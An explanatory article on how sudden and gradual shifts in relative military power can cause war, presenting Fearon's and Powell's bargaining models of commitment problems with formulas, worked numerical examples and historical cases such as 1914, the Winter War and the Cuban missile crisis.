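# Sudden Shifts in Relative Power and the Risk of War

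## What a sudden power shift is and why it is thought dangerous

A sudden power shift is a large change in one state's strength relative to another's that happens all at once or over a short time. Many scholars of war think such shifts are dangerous because a state that expects to lose relative power soon may prefer to fight while it is still strong, even if its rival has no plan to attack it.

Suppose two states claim the same province, and one of them is building a railway to the border that will open next year. It can move and feed 50,000 soldiers there today, and will be able to support 200,000 once the line opens, even if neither army grows. The other state would then have to defend any agreement it reaches this year against a force four times as large. If it is ever going to fight over the province, it is better off doing so before the railway opens.

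### Relative power and how it changes

Relative power is a state's strength measured against a particular rival. Formal models usually represent it as a single number, the probability that the state would win a war against that rival. A state can grow richer and better armed every year and still decline in relative power if its rival grows faster. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), pointed out that such a state may have reason to strike. In Levy's account, this motive depends on leaders' perceptions, which can be wrong. Two governments may even each believe that time favours the other. Levy suggests the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as a possible case, with France afraid of a rising Prussia and Prussia worried about French army reforms.

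The rising state is the one whose relative power is expected to grow, and the declining state is its rival. These labels describe how relative power is changing, not which state is stronger. A declining state that considers war is usually still the stronger of the two, because a state that would lose now has little reason to fight now. A power transition is a shift in which the rising state overtakes the declining one in total strength.

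A gradual power shift takes many years and usually comes from unequal economic growth. Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), uses the term "step-level" for sudden shifts, caused by such things as arms sales, new railways and technological breakthroughs. Other writers call them "discontinuous" or "large and rapid". *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Nuno Monteiro's summary of his work with Alexandre Debs, attributes most large and rapid shifts to military investment and describes those from economic growth as rare. So a sudden shift usually begins with a decision, which a rival may be able to observe and try to reverse.

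Writers on the subject often conflate a shift's size, its speed, and whether it carries a state across a threshold. A rise in one state's chance of victory from 50 to 70 per cent is the same size whether it takes forty years or one.

The size of a shift affects the motive for war most directly. The further the balance of power is going to move, the worse the declining state would do in a later war, and the more it would have to concede to avoid one. Levy therefore expects large shifts to be more dangerous than small ones, and permanent shifts more dangerous than temporary ones.

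Levy is more hesitant about speed, but gives two reasons why it might matter. Leaders rarely know how far a rival will rise, so they may take a fast rise as a sign of a large one. A fast rise also leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival, and force becomes more attractive as these alternatives disappear. Levy credits A. F. K. Organski and William Thompson with the further suggestion that a rapid rise may make the rising state itself readier to fight, though he thought this effect weaker than the one on the declining state.

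A threshold is a level of capability at which a state becomes able to do something it could not do before. The clearest example is a first nuclear weapon. A state can cross a threshold and still be much weaker than its rival overall, so whether it is overtaking that rival is a poor guide to danger in such cases. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 even though it did not fear that Iraq would soon surpass it in overall strength. Levy thinks limited shifts are most likely to provoke force when they cross a threshold.

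A sudden shift can be foreseen years ahead when it comes from crossing a threshold. A nuclear programme or a railway may take a decade to complete, with most of its military effect arriving at the end. Preventive action depends on such warning, because a state that does not see a shift coming cannot forestall it.

### Preventive and preemptive war

A state starts a preventive war to stop an expected loss of relative power, reasoning that fighting now is better than fighting or conceding later. It starts a preemptive war because it believes the enemy is about to attack. Levy classifies Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields as preemptive and its attack on the Iraqi reactor as preventive.

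Preemption and prevention differ in motive as well as timing. A preemptor would rather avoid war, but thinks one is coming and wants the advantage of striking first. A preventer wants a war soon to avoid a worse one later, but does not necessarily strike first. Which side attacked first is therefore weak evidence of why a war happened. According to Levy, who relies on the historian Fritz Fischer, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed.

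James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares the preemptive problem to one facing two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Fearon doubts that many wars fit this picture in its pure form. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the benefits of attacking first, he finds none who reasoned that this advantage alone made war unavoidable. He considers preventive motives more common and more important.

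The boundary between preventive war and preemption can blur. The less time a declining state has left to correct its position, the closer its situation comes to preemption. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, relates the two for a different reason. In his account, a state that could strike first but holds back gives its opponent the chance to do so, which is itself a change in relative power.

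"Preventive war" is also a troublesome label because most wars have several causes. Levy could think of no war that the preventive motive would have been enough to cause by itself. He prefers the term "preventive motivation", the wish to fight now because of expected decline, which may contribute more or less to a given war. Other scholars use "preventive" more broadly, to include wars against a loss of prestige or a breakdown of international order. Levy limits it to military responses to an adverse shift in military power, because he thinks the broader meanings put too many different causes under one name.

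### Why war needs explaining

A state's expectation that it will be weaker later does not fully explain why it would fight now. War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever the two sides end up with afterwards, they could both have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. Fearon therefore argued that any explanation of war that assumes rational leaders has to show what stopped them from finding a settlement that both preferred to war.

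In his example, two players quarrel over $100. They can agree on a division and each keep the agreed share, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less the $20). Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them more than that, such as $50 each or $31 and $69, is better for both than fighting.

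The set of such settlements is the bargaining range. Let *p* be the probability that state A would win a war against state B, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to each, measured as fractions of the value of what they dispute. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that interval is the total cost of the war, so the interval exists whenever war is costly.

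The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that either the thing in dispute can be divided or one side can compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon considered none of these assumptions especially demanding.

A change in relative power moves the bargaining range without closing it. If A's chance of winning the $100 rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the range of settlements acceptable to both states moves from $30–$70 for A to $60–$100. B is much worse off, but both still prefer some settlements to fighting. Fearon therefore rejected the common argument that an expected shift in power is enough by itself to make war rational. Something else must prevent the states from striking a bargain that covers both the present and the future.

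The explanation for war that applies to power shifts is the commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. Secrecy can also cause wars, even without a shift in power. States have reason to hide or exaggerate their forces and resolve, and a government that misjudges its rival may demand too much.

In the railway example, the state building the line does not want to be attacked before the line is finished, so it would gladly offer generous terms now and promise to respect them afterwards. But once the trains are running, it could demand more and get it, and no court or police force has the power to hold it to its promise. The other government can foresee this. Even if that government received the whole province this year, this may not make up for what it would have to give away in every later year.

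On this account, as Fearon stressed, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It need not expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait, where the worry was the bargaining leverage Iraq would gain from controlling so much oil. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, even if it took Saudi Arabia too. The argument also doesn't require a misunderstanding or an unusually aggressive rival. Both governments may understand each other's aims perfectly and agree about the military balance, and the rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength would still not be credible. Powell later worked out a general condition for how large and rapid a shift has to be before every peaceful deal fails in this way.

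### Power transition theory

Power transition theory, which is older and better known, also links war to changing power and is easily confused with the argument about sudden shifts. It began with Organski's *World Politics*, and he and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* (1980). It traces major wars to differences in how fast the dominant nation and its main challenger grow economically, socially and politically. It concerns slow overtaking at the top of the international system, and in its usual form a dissatisfied challenger starts the war. The argument about sudden shifts can apply to any two rivals, need not involve overtaking, and places the motive for war in the declining state. Kim and Morrow (1992) questioned whether the moment of overtaking has any special importance. They argued that a predictable shift should have the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it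 brings that state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's capabilities. They added that rational states would grant such demands as the balance moved, so grievances should not build up until they cause a great war. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found that power transitions have been remarkably rare and reported little support for the theory's main predictions. If they are right, that counts against power transition theory but has little bearing on the argument about sudden shifts.

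### Kinds of evidence

Formal models such as Fearon's can show that the argument is coherent and which assumptions it needs, but not how often real governments face the situation being modeled. They also treat power as a single quantity, whereas Levy notes that in the mid-1930s France most feared the German army and Britain most feared the German air force.

Case histories give more direct evidence of motives. Minutes, letters and war plans can show whether leaders expected to decline and whether they gave that as a reason to fight. These records can mislead, because a government that wants a war of conquest has an incentive to describe it as a regrettable necessity. Researchers may also be tempted to study only the shifts that ended in war. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* avoids this by comparing twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, some of which passed peacefully.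 It attributes the difference to the declining state's military strategy, with war likely where that state planned a war of manoeuvre and peace likely where it planned one of attrition. Twelve cases are enough to make this explanation plausible, but too few to rule out many alternatives.

Counts of wars cover far more cases. With data on many pairs of states over many years, a researcher can test whether war follows power shifts more often than it occurs without them. Their weakness is measurement. The standard indices add up soldiers, industrial output and population, which track gradual change well enough. Levy objects that they miss most of the sudden shifts that historians connect with preventive war, because a finished railway or a nearly finished bomb hardly changes any of the totals. A count that finds no effect of growth rates may therefore be weak evidence about sudden shifts.

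Experiments let researchers change the size or speed of a shift while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with historical cases. In the laboratory, volunteers bargain over small sums of money as their strength changes. In surveys, respondents read about an imaginary crisis and say whether they would support an attack. These studies can show that a shift by itself makes people more willing to fight. It is much harder to tell how far the result applies to a cabinet that has weeks to deliberate and risks losing its country.

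## How a large and fast shift can make every peaceful deal fail

A rising state whose promises nobody believes can still avoid war if it concedes enough before it becomes strong. Whether it can depends on how much it can hand over in that time and how much its rival expects to lose afterwards. Fearon described this problem in 1995 with a short model of preventive war. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell derived a general condition under which every peaceful deal fails, and he applied it to several kinds of war in a 2006 article.

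### Fearon's model

Two states dispute a prize that yields benefits worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly revenue of a province. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. War ends the bargaining, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. Both states value later benefits less than present ones, so a payoff one period from now is worth only *δ* times the same payoff today, where *δ*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If *δ* is 0.95, next year's revenue is worth 95 per cent of this year's.

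The rising state would win a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first period and with a higher probability, *p*<sub>2</sub>, in every later one. Both states know this. Once it is stronger, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves its rival with no more than the rival could get by fighting from its weaker position. All the rising state can do to placate its rival beforehand is to demand nothing in the first period, and Fearon showed that even this is too little whenever

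*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)²

Here *c*<sub>B</sub> is the declining state's one-time cost of war. War therefore follows when the loss of power is large compared with the cost of fighting. If the states are very patient, so that *δ* is close to 1, the right-hand side is almost zero and nearly any rise in the other state's power is enough to cause war.

The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting larger demands, its bargaining position would not worsen, and it would have no reason to attack in the first period. But when the second period comes, the declining state will do better by giving in than by fighting, so the rising state can ignore its threat to fight.

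### Powell's condition

In Fearon's model the rising state takes everything it can once it is strong. Powell's condition is harder to meet, because the deal must fail even if the rising state is as generous as it can credibly promise to be. He also measured the cost of war differently, as a share *d* of all present and future benefits, so war remains costly however patient the states are.

The whole stream of benefits is worth 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *δ*). Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is *p* now and will be *p* + *D* from the next period on. The value of war to each state is its chance of winning multiplied by what survives the fighting:

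- for the declining state now, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*)
- for the rising state next period, (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*)

The rising state can give up the entire prize in the current period, which is worth 1. For later periods it can promise its rival everything except what it could then take by force. A promise of more than that would not be credible, because the rising state would do better to fight than to keep it. Its best credible offer is therefore

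1 + *δ*[1/(1 − *δ*) − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*)]

If the declining state can expect more than this from war, it fights. Put another way, war follows if the declining state's war value now, plus the rising state's discounted war value next period, exceeds the value of the whole prize. No division of the benefits can then satisfy both. Multiplying everything by 1 − *δ* turns the totals into amounts per period:

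(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *δ*(*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*) > 1

As *δ* approaches 1, *p* cancels out and the condition reduces to

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*

The left-hand side is what a very patient declining state loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right-hand side is what a war destroys. Since *p* no longer appears, the condition does not depend on whether the rising state overtakes the other, which is consistent with Kim and Morrow's doubts about the importance of overtaking.

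The shift needed to make every peaceful deal fail grows quickly as war becomes more destructive. If war would destroy 5 per cent of the prize, a rise of just over 5 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough. If it would destroy 20 per cent, the rise has to exceed 25 points, and at 40 per cent it has to exceed 67. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no rise is large enough, because a probability cannot increase by more than 100 points.

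### A worked example

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 0.40 to 0.70 next year, and that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 per year to the declining state. Fighting next year will be worth 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 per year to the rising state. War follows if 0.48 + 0.56*δ* is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor *δ* above about 0.93. Governments that discount the future by less than about 8 per cent a year meet this condition.

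With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole stream of benefits is worth 20 years' revenue. In the same units, the declining state can expect 9.6 from fighting now. The rising state will be able to expect 11.2 from fighting next year, so it can credibly promise its rival at most 8.8 from then on, which is worth 8.36 today. Adding all of this year's revenue brings its best offer to 9.36. This is 0.24, or about three months' revenue, less than the declining state expects from fighting, so the states fight a war that destroys 4 years' revenue.

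The rising state is poor today and cannot pledge its future wealth. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this problem to a shortage of ready money and notes that loans or help from a third party would ease it. In the example, an outside power would prevent the war by giving the declining state slightly more than 0.24 to keep the peace.

Suppose the same rise comes in six yearly steps of 0.05. A very patient declining state loses 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 per year from each step, far less than the 0.20 that war would destroy, so the rise never meets Powell's condition. Two steps of 0.15 would not meet it either. The total change is the same in all three cases, but spreading it out gives the rising state time to make concessions before its rise is complete. Peace is still not guaranteed, because Powell's condition compares only one period with the next,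 and *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) showed that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war.

The risk of war also depends on who sets the terms. The figure of 0.93 assumes that the declining state keeps all the savings from avoiding war, even after it has become weaker. If the rising state instead demands everything it can, as in Fearon's model, the declining state can expect only 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 per year. The one-step shift then leads to war at any discount factor above about 0.68. Meeting Powell's condition is therefore enough for war, but a shift that fails to meet it may still lead to war if the rising state demands most of the savings.

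### Where such large shifts could come from

Powell found the same structure in models of several conflicts within countries. In one model, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs during an economic crisis, when the rich would lose little by staging a coup. The majority would like to prevent a coup by promising the rich years of low taxes. But the crisis will probably soon pass, and the threat of a coup with it, so the rich do not believe the promise and seize power while they can.

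The strongest statistical support for the mechanism comes from American state politics. Rui de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives who controlled a legislature but expected to lose it were more likely to propose giving the governor a line-item veto, the power to strike out individual spending items. This let them protect their policies before they lost control, but it also limited their own freedom of action. Powell considers the finding a poor guide to armed conflict. A few seats can change control of a legislature because strong institutions give the majority special powers, but it is less clear what could shift military power as much at once. He suspects that differences in economic growth are too small to do it.

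An advantage to striking first could make every peaceful deal fail. Suppose each of two equally matched states would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked and 0.35 if it waited to be attacked, and war would again destroy a fifth of the prize. Each state would need at least 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 of the prize to refrain from attacking. The two shares add up to 1.04, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both.

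Powell therefore counts holding back as a shift in power, because it raises the opponent's chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.65. This increase of 0.30 requires no change in weapons or wealth, but it is as large as the one in the worked example, and the same condition applies. If a state's chance of winning is *p* + *f* when it attacks and *p* − *f* when it is attacked, the increase is 2*f*, and very patient states fight when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

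Fearon cautioned that an "offensive advantage" can rule out every stable settlement only if attacking improves a state's odds of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of stable settlements narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war may become less attractive to states that care most about survival. Fearon doubted that better odds for the attacker often cause war by themselves. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements and so make other problems harder to solve.

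### Territory and other sources of power

States often bargain over sources of strength, such as high ground, ports or fortifications, so a concession strengthens the other side in the next round of bargaining. Fearon's example is the Soviet demand in 1939 for tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

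*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that the states never fight if each small piece of territory changes the military balance only slightly. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each just small enough that its rival is no worse off accepting than fighting. The rival therefore gives way a little at a time instead of resisting the first demand. Powell also explains this result in his own article.

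War becomes possible when the territory includes a feature such as a mountain pass or a river line, so that even the smallest useful concession causes a jump in the balance of power. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can be enough if the states are very patient. Powell showed that this depends on which state has the bargaining power. If the state being asked to cede territory can keep the savings from avoiding war, they offset part of its loss, and the jump has to exceed *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. This is the same threshold as for preventive war, and it equals 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the prize. Powell thought jumps this large were less plausible than the small ones that rivers and ridges commonly produce.

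### Why uncertainty is not a complete explanation

Most formal work on war before Powell's article attributed it to uncertainty about a rival's strength or resolve. In the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its rival would accept would always concede it, however large the concession. The state would offer just what the rival could expect from fighting, and would keep what the war would have destroyed. States in these models fight only because they guess wrongly and offer too little.

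Powell argued that this gives an odd account of Britain in 1939. British leaders were deeply unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and their growing concessions fit a government testing what would satisfy him. But after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became increasingly confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy, so continuing uncertainty was not why they went to war. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

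Powell thinks Hitler's uncertainty about whether Britain would fight explains the timing of the war better than its occurrence. Hitler cancelled an attack on Poland planned for 26 August after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles and that Italy was not ready to fight. On the eve of the actual invasion he still expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell accepts that Hitler would probably not have forced the crisis that spring had he known Britain would stand firm. But in the summer of 1940, Hitler responded to Britain's plain refusal to negotiate by launching an air offensive and preparing an invasion.

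The case is good evidence that states may fight after they have learned what the other side wants, but it does not establish that a power shift was the reason. Long civil wars are similarly hard to explain by uncertainty. A quarter of civil wars last at least ten years, and by then each side should know the other's strength well. Powell describes the turn towards commitment problems as a research bet, since no theorem rules out uncertainty as a cause of prolonged fighting. He also expects many wars to involve both, with uncertainty contributing to the outbreak and a commitment problem keeping the fighting going.

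### What the model assumes

Powell's condition takes the power shift as given, but governments choose how much to spend on arms, and a state that expects to fall behind may be able to close part of the gap. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state would not limit its own future strength to avoid being attacked.

The states also have to foresee the shift, though not with certainty. Powell's general version allows for chance by using the rising state's average war value across the possible outcomes. If the jump from 0.40 to 0.70 will happen either next year or never, very patient states meet the condition only if it is more than about 83 per cent likely to happen. At even odds the expected rise is just 0.15, too small to make every deal fail. A weapons programme that may fail is therefore a weaker reason for war than one that is nearly finished, even if both would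 have the same effect once complete.

In the basic model, each state acts as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxed this assumption in a model where the government is one of two domestic factions and winning a war would improve its chance of staying in office. War can then occur where two unified states would keep the peace. The government may reject a settlement that would benefit the country as a whole, because the opposition cannot promise to share the gains after taking power.

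In the basic model, peace costs nothing because neither side has to pay for the forces that deter an attack. Powell showed that adding this expense can make war attractive even without a shift in power, if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. President Eisenhower expressed a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

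The prize does not have to be divisible, however. Two states could draw lots for something they cannot split, with the same odds as in a war, and both would be better off for avoiding the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser could refuse to accept the result, so Powell treats such disputes as commitment problems too.

It is harder to defend the model's assumption that the victor takes the prize and never has to bargain with the loser again. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the argument doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the war. A defeated state may survive, rebuild and rise again. If it can do so within a few years, victory is worth much less to the declining state than permanent control of the prize would be, and war is worthwhile only if the shift in power is larger than Powell's condition implies.

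## When sudden shifts stay peaceful and slow ones do not

A shift large and fast enough to meet Powell's condition may still pass without war, because the rising state may be able to limit its own rise, or its rival may deter it from arming. Amann and Leonhardt (2013) also found in *Commitment Problems and War in International Bargaining* that a commitment problem need not cause war even when bargaining positions change substantially. According to other work, slow shifts, which seemed fairly safe in the basic model, can also lead to war.

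### Bargaining over power itself

In the basic model, the rising state can offer its rival only a share of the prize. In Chadefaux's model, each offer divides the two states' military resources as well as the disputed territory, and a state's chance of winning a war depends on its share of those resources. He proves that the states never fight if they can divide the resources in any proportion and the resources have no use except in war, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

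A rising state cannot bind itself to make modest demands once it is strong, but it can avoid war by disarming. In the earlier worked example, its chance of winning was going to jump from 0.40 to 0.70, and with a discount factor of 0.95 its best offer fell just short of what its rival could expect from war. If it gave up enough weapons to hold its later chance of winning to 0.68, its best offer would be sufficient. A state that intended to demand everything it could get would have to hold that chance to about 0.43, giving up nearly all of its rise.

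Governments have often made agreements of this kind. A demilitarised zone keeps armies away from the border and so reduces the advantage of striking first. Chadefaux cites the Rhineland after 1919, the zone that has divided Korea since 1953, and several zones between Israel and its neighbours. Some governments have acted alone, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in 1988 with a reduction of 500,000 troops that made a Soviet surprise attack in Europe almost impossible. Such gestures can fail. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered his troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border. General Joffre later had the order reversed, and France and Germany were at war within days.

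Other agreements deal with slower changes. After the First World War the United States was building a navy that would soon have overtaken Britain's, and relations between them became tense. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, which meant giving up 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. States have also traded territory, which is a source of future strength. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria in 1769, Russia looked for a way to compensate Austria. The two eventually joined Prussia in taking land from Poland, a weaker neighbour, and this preserved peace among the great powers.

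Chadefaux interprets the Cuban missile crisis the same way. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He argues that the missiles, once operational, would have greatly increased Soviet bargaining power, and that the two governments avoided direct conflict by negotiating over the missiles themselves. The Soviet Union removed them in return for an American pledge not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

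The missiles suited this kind of bargain because the Soviet Union could ship them home without weakening the rest of its forces, and American aircraft could check that they had gone. It is less clear that the bargain prevented a war. A nuclear war could have destroyed far more than half the value of anything in dispute. If so, by Powell's condition, no shift in power would have been large enough to rule out a peaceful deal.

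The proof also leaves out rearmament. Chadefaux's model has only two periods, so a state that gives up weapons in the first cannot rebuild and use them later. A real state could disarm, wait for the danger to pass and then rearm. Its rival can accept that risk if rebuilding would be slow and conspicuous, as it is with battleships, but not if the state could rebuild the weapons in a few months.

The number of wars such bargains have prevented is hard to establish. Chadefaux thinks the recorded cases understate it, because a government that expects an arms programme to alarm its rival may never begin the programme. The Duc de Choiseul, a French foreign minister in the eighteenth century, kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's for this reason. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because the absence of negotiation could also count as evidence for the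 theory.

### Why states cannot always trade power away

If Chadefaux is right, a power shift between two states can never explain a war by itself. An explanation must also show what stopped the states from bargaining over the shift. He identifies several obstacles, most of them common.

Some sources of power cannot be divided into small enough concessions. A state cannot give up half of its first nuclear weapon. Giving up the whole weapon may concede so much that the state has reason to fear its rival's future demands, but a smaller concession may not satisfy the rival. Other sources of power, such as soldiers' training, morale and knowledge, cannot be handed over. Chadefaux considers this problem less serious because these qualities win wars only in combination with material forces, so a state with very good soldiers could give up more equipment instead.

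Many sources of power are useful for more than war. Land supports factories and farms as well as armies, and a country that slowed its economy to reassure its neighbours would be poorer as well as weaker. Chadefaux doubts that China, for example, would accept this. Fearon found that states bargaining over such assets never fight if each small piece changes the military balance only slightly. Chadefaux shows that this result depends on both states valuing the future equally. A declining state that cares about later years will want a large transfer now, to stay strong enough to protect its share, but a rising state that cares mainly about the present will refuse. He speculates that the most dangerous pairing is a patient, declining autocracy and an impatient, rising democracy, but concedes that nobody can directly observe how much a state values the future.

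A third party can give a state reason not to disarm, even when disarming would prevent a war. Suppose state B has separate disputes with A and C, and C is declining relative to B. To reassure C, B would have to reduce its forces, but this would also weaken it against A. If enough is at stake in the dispute with A, or B would lose little in a war against C, B does better to fight C. Each additional rival increases what B would lose by disarming. Chadefaux's version of this argument excludes alliances, and B might be able to disarm more safely with an ally against A.

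Domestic politics can also undermine arms agreements. Many Japanese officers and right-wing politicians regarded the London Naval Treaty of 1930 as a betrayal, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had signed it, was the target of an assassination attempt that year. Even a leader who survives such opposition cannot bind a successor. If the declining state thinks a military faction may take power and rearm, an agreement with the present government may not reassure it.

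### Arming in the open and in secret

A government that could cause a sudden shift by arming will first consider how its rival is likely to respond. Debs and Monteiro (2014) modelled this choice. If the rival can see an arms programme and would rather fight than let it finish, starting the programme leads to war while the arming state is still weak. In the worked example, such a war is worth only 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 of the prize per year to the rising state. It could get at least as much from a settlement that reflected its present strength, and it would also save the cost of the weapons. It therefore does not arm, and the rival has no reason to start a war to prevent a shift.

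Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace always prevails when arming is perfectly visible. Small programmes may go ahead, because stopping them is not worth a war, but the threat of attack deters large ones. In their model, a state would be least willing to openly attempt the shifts that look most dangerous in Powell's model.

Secrecy weakens this deterrent. A state may hope to finish its weapons before its rival notices, when it is too late to stop it. The rival knows this, and may attack without proof. Suppose a successful secret programme would leave the rival worse off by 40 units, and an attack to forestall it would leave the rival worse off by 10, whether or not the programme existed. An attack is then worthwhile if the rival thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the other state is arming.

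The rival's suspicion will tend to settle around a 25 per cent chance that the state is arming. If the rival were more suspicious, it would always attack, and arming would be a waste of money. If it were less suspicious, it would never attack without proof, and secret arming would be much safer. At 25 per cent, three out of four attacks made without proof hit a state that is not arming. If better aircraft reduced the cost of an attack from 10 to 4, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, and nine out of ten such attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro therefore conclude that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to fall on states that are not arming, as happened to Iraq in 2003.

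War in this model requires both uncertainty and a commitment problem. The threat of attack would keep the other state from arming if there were no uncertainty. Without a commitment problem, an agreement made today would still hold after the weapons were finished, so the rival would have little to fear from them. Debs and Monteiro give a central place to uncertainty about what an opponent is building, whereas Powell had played down uncertainty about what an opponent would accept.

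Defenders of the older argument can reply that there is often no decision to arm that a threat could deter. Economic growth may shift power by itself, and a government may build a railway for trade and gain a military advantage as well. Deterrence also requires a government to believe the threat of attack. A government that doubts its rival's willingness to fight may arm openly and find out too late that it was wrong. The threat also fails to deter a state that expects to be attacked whether or not it arms, because that state has good reason to arm.

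### Slow shifts

Spreading the worked example's rise over six yearly steps seemed to make it much safer, but this protection has limits. Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that a declining state that looks beyond the next step may be able to tolerate each step on its own and still prefer war to the whole series.

The rising state can always wait until its rise is complete and fight then. It will not keep to any settlement worth less to it than that, so the declining state cannot count on getting more than what remains. If the rise takes *n* periods and *D* now stands for the whole of it, every peaceful deal fails when

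(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *δ*<sup>*n*</sup>(*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*) > 1

When *n* is 1, this is Powell's condition. For the six-step rise from 0.40 to 0.70, the condition becomes 0.48 + 0.56*δ*<sup>6</sup> > 1, which is true when the discount factor is above about 0.988. The same rise leads to war when the discount factor is above about 0.964 if it happens in two steps of 0.15, and above about 0.93 if it happens in a single jump.

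In this condition, speed matters only through discounting. A slower rise leaves more time for concessions and delays the point at which the rising state becomes strong. With a discount factor of 0.95, a state that rises over six years can offer its rival the equivalent of 11.8 years' revenue. The rival could expect only 9.6 from war, so they can agree. With a one-year jump, the best offer was 9.36, less than the rival could expect from war. As the discount factor approaches 1, however, a few years of concessions matter little compared with all the years that follow. The condition then reduces to *D*(1 − *d*) > *d* for any number of steps, and only the total size of the rise matters.

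Perhaps few governments are patient enough for the slowest shifts to matter. A discount factor of 0.988 means discounting the future by about 1.2 per cent a year. If the same rise took forty years, it would matter only to a government that discounted the future by less than 0.2 per cent a year. Governments would also need to forecast the balance of power decades ahead, which they have seldom done well.

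These thresholds again hold only if the rising state is generous. If it takes as much as possible at every step, the declining state can expect only 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 per year after the first step, compared with 0.48 from fighting at once. The first year's revenue makes up the difference only if the discount factor is below about 0.93. A hard bargainer that rises over six years is therefore about as dangerous as a generous state that rises in one.

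Krainin also found that war may come after a delay. Suppose both states know that the jump from 0.40 to 0.70 will happen in ten years, and their discount factor is 0.95. Neither gains by fighting immediately, because each year of peace postpones the destruction and provides revenue to share. Peaceful deals remain possible until the last year before the jump, when all of them fail. A long peace during a rival's build-up is therefore poor evidence that the build-up is harmless.

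### Shifts whose course is uncertain

In all these calculations, states know how power will change, or at least know the odds. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) assume instead that states have to estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in their model, but fewer than in models where states know how power will shift.

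Their result applies especially to a state that suddenly gains an advantage. Such a state is often thought to have a window of opportunity, because it may lose the advantage if it waits. Suppose its chance of winning has jumped from 0.40 to 0.70 and is certain to return to 0.40 next year. It is now a declining state, and the 30-percentage-point drop it faces exceeds the 25-point threshold for very patient states when war destroys a fifth of the prize.

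But a state that judges the future partly from its present strength will expect some of the gain to last. If it expects to keep half, it anticipates a chance of 0.55 next year, a fall of 15 points, so a peaceful deal is possible. With these numbers, expecting to keep just over a sixth of the gain is enough to avoid war. An uncertain shock therefore creates no commitment problem when the expected reversal is small compared with the cost of fighting. Bas and Schub report that tests on power shifts and interstate wars support their model.

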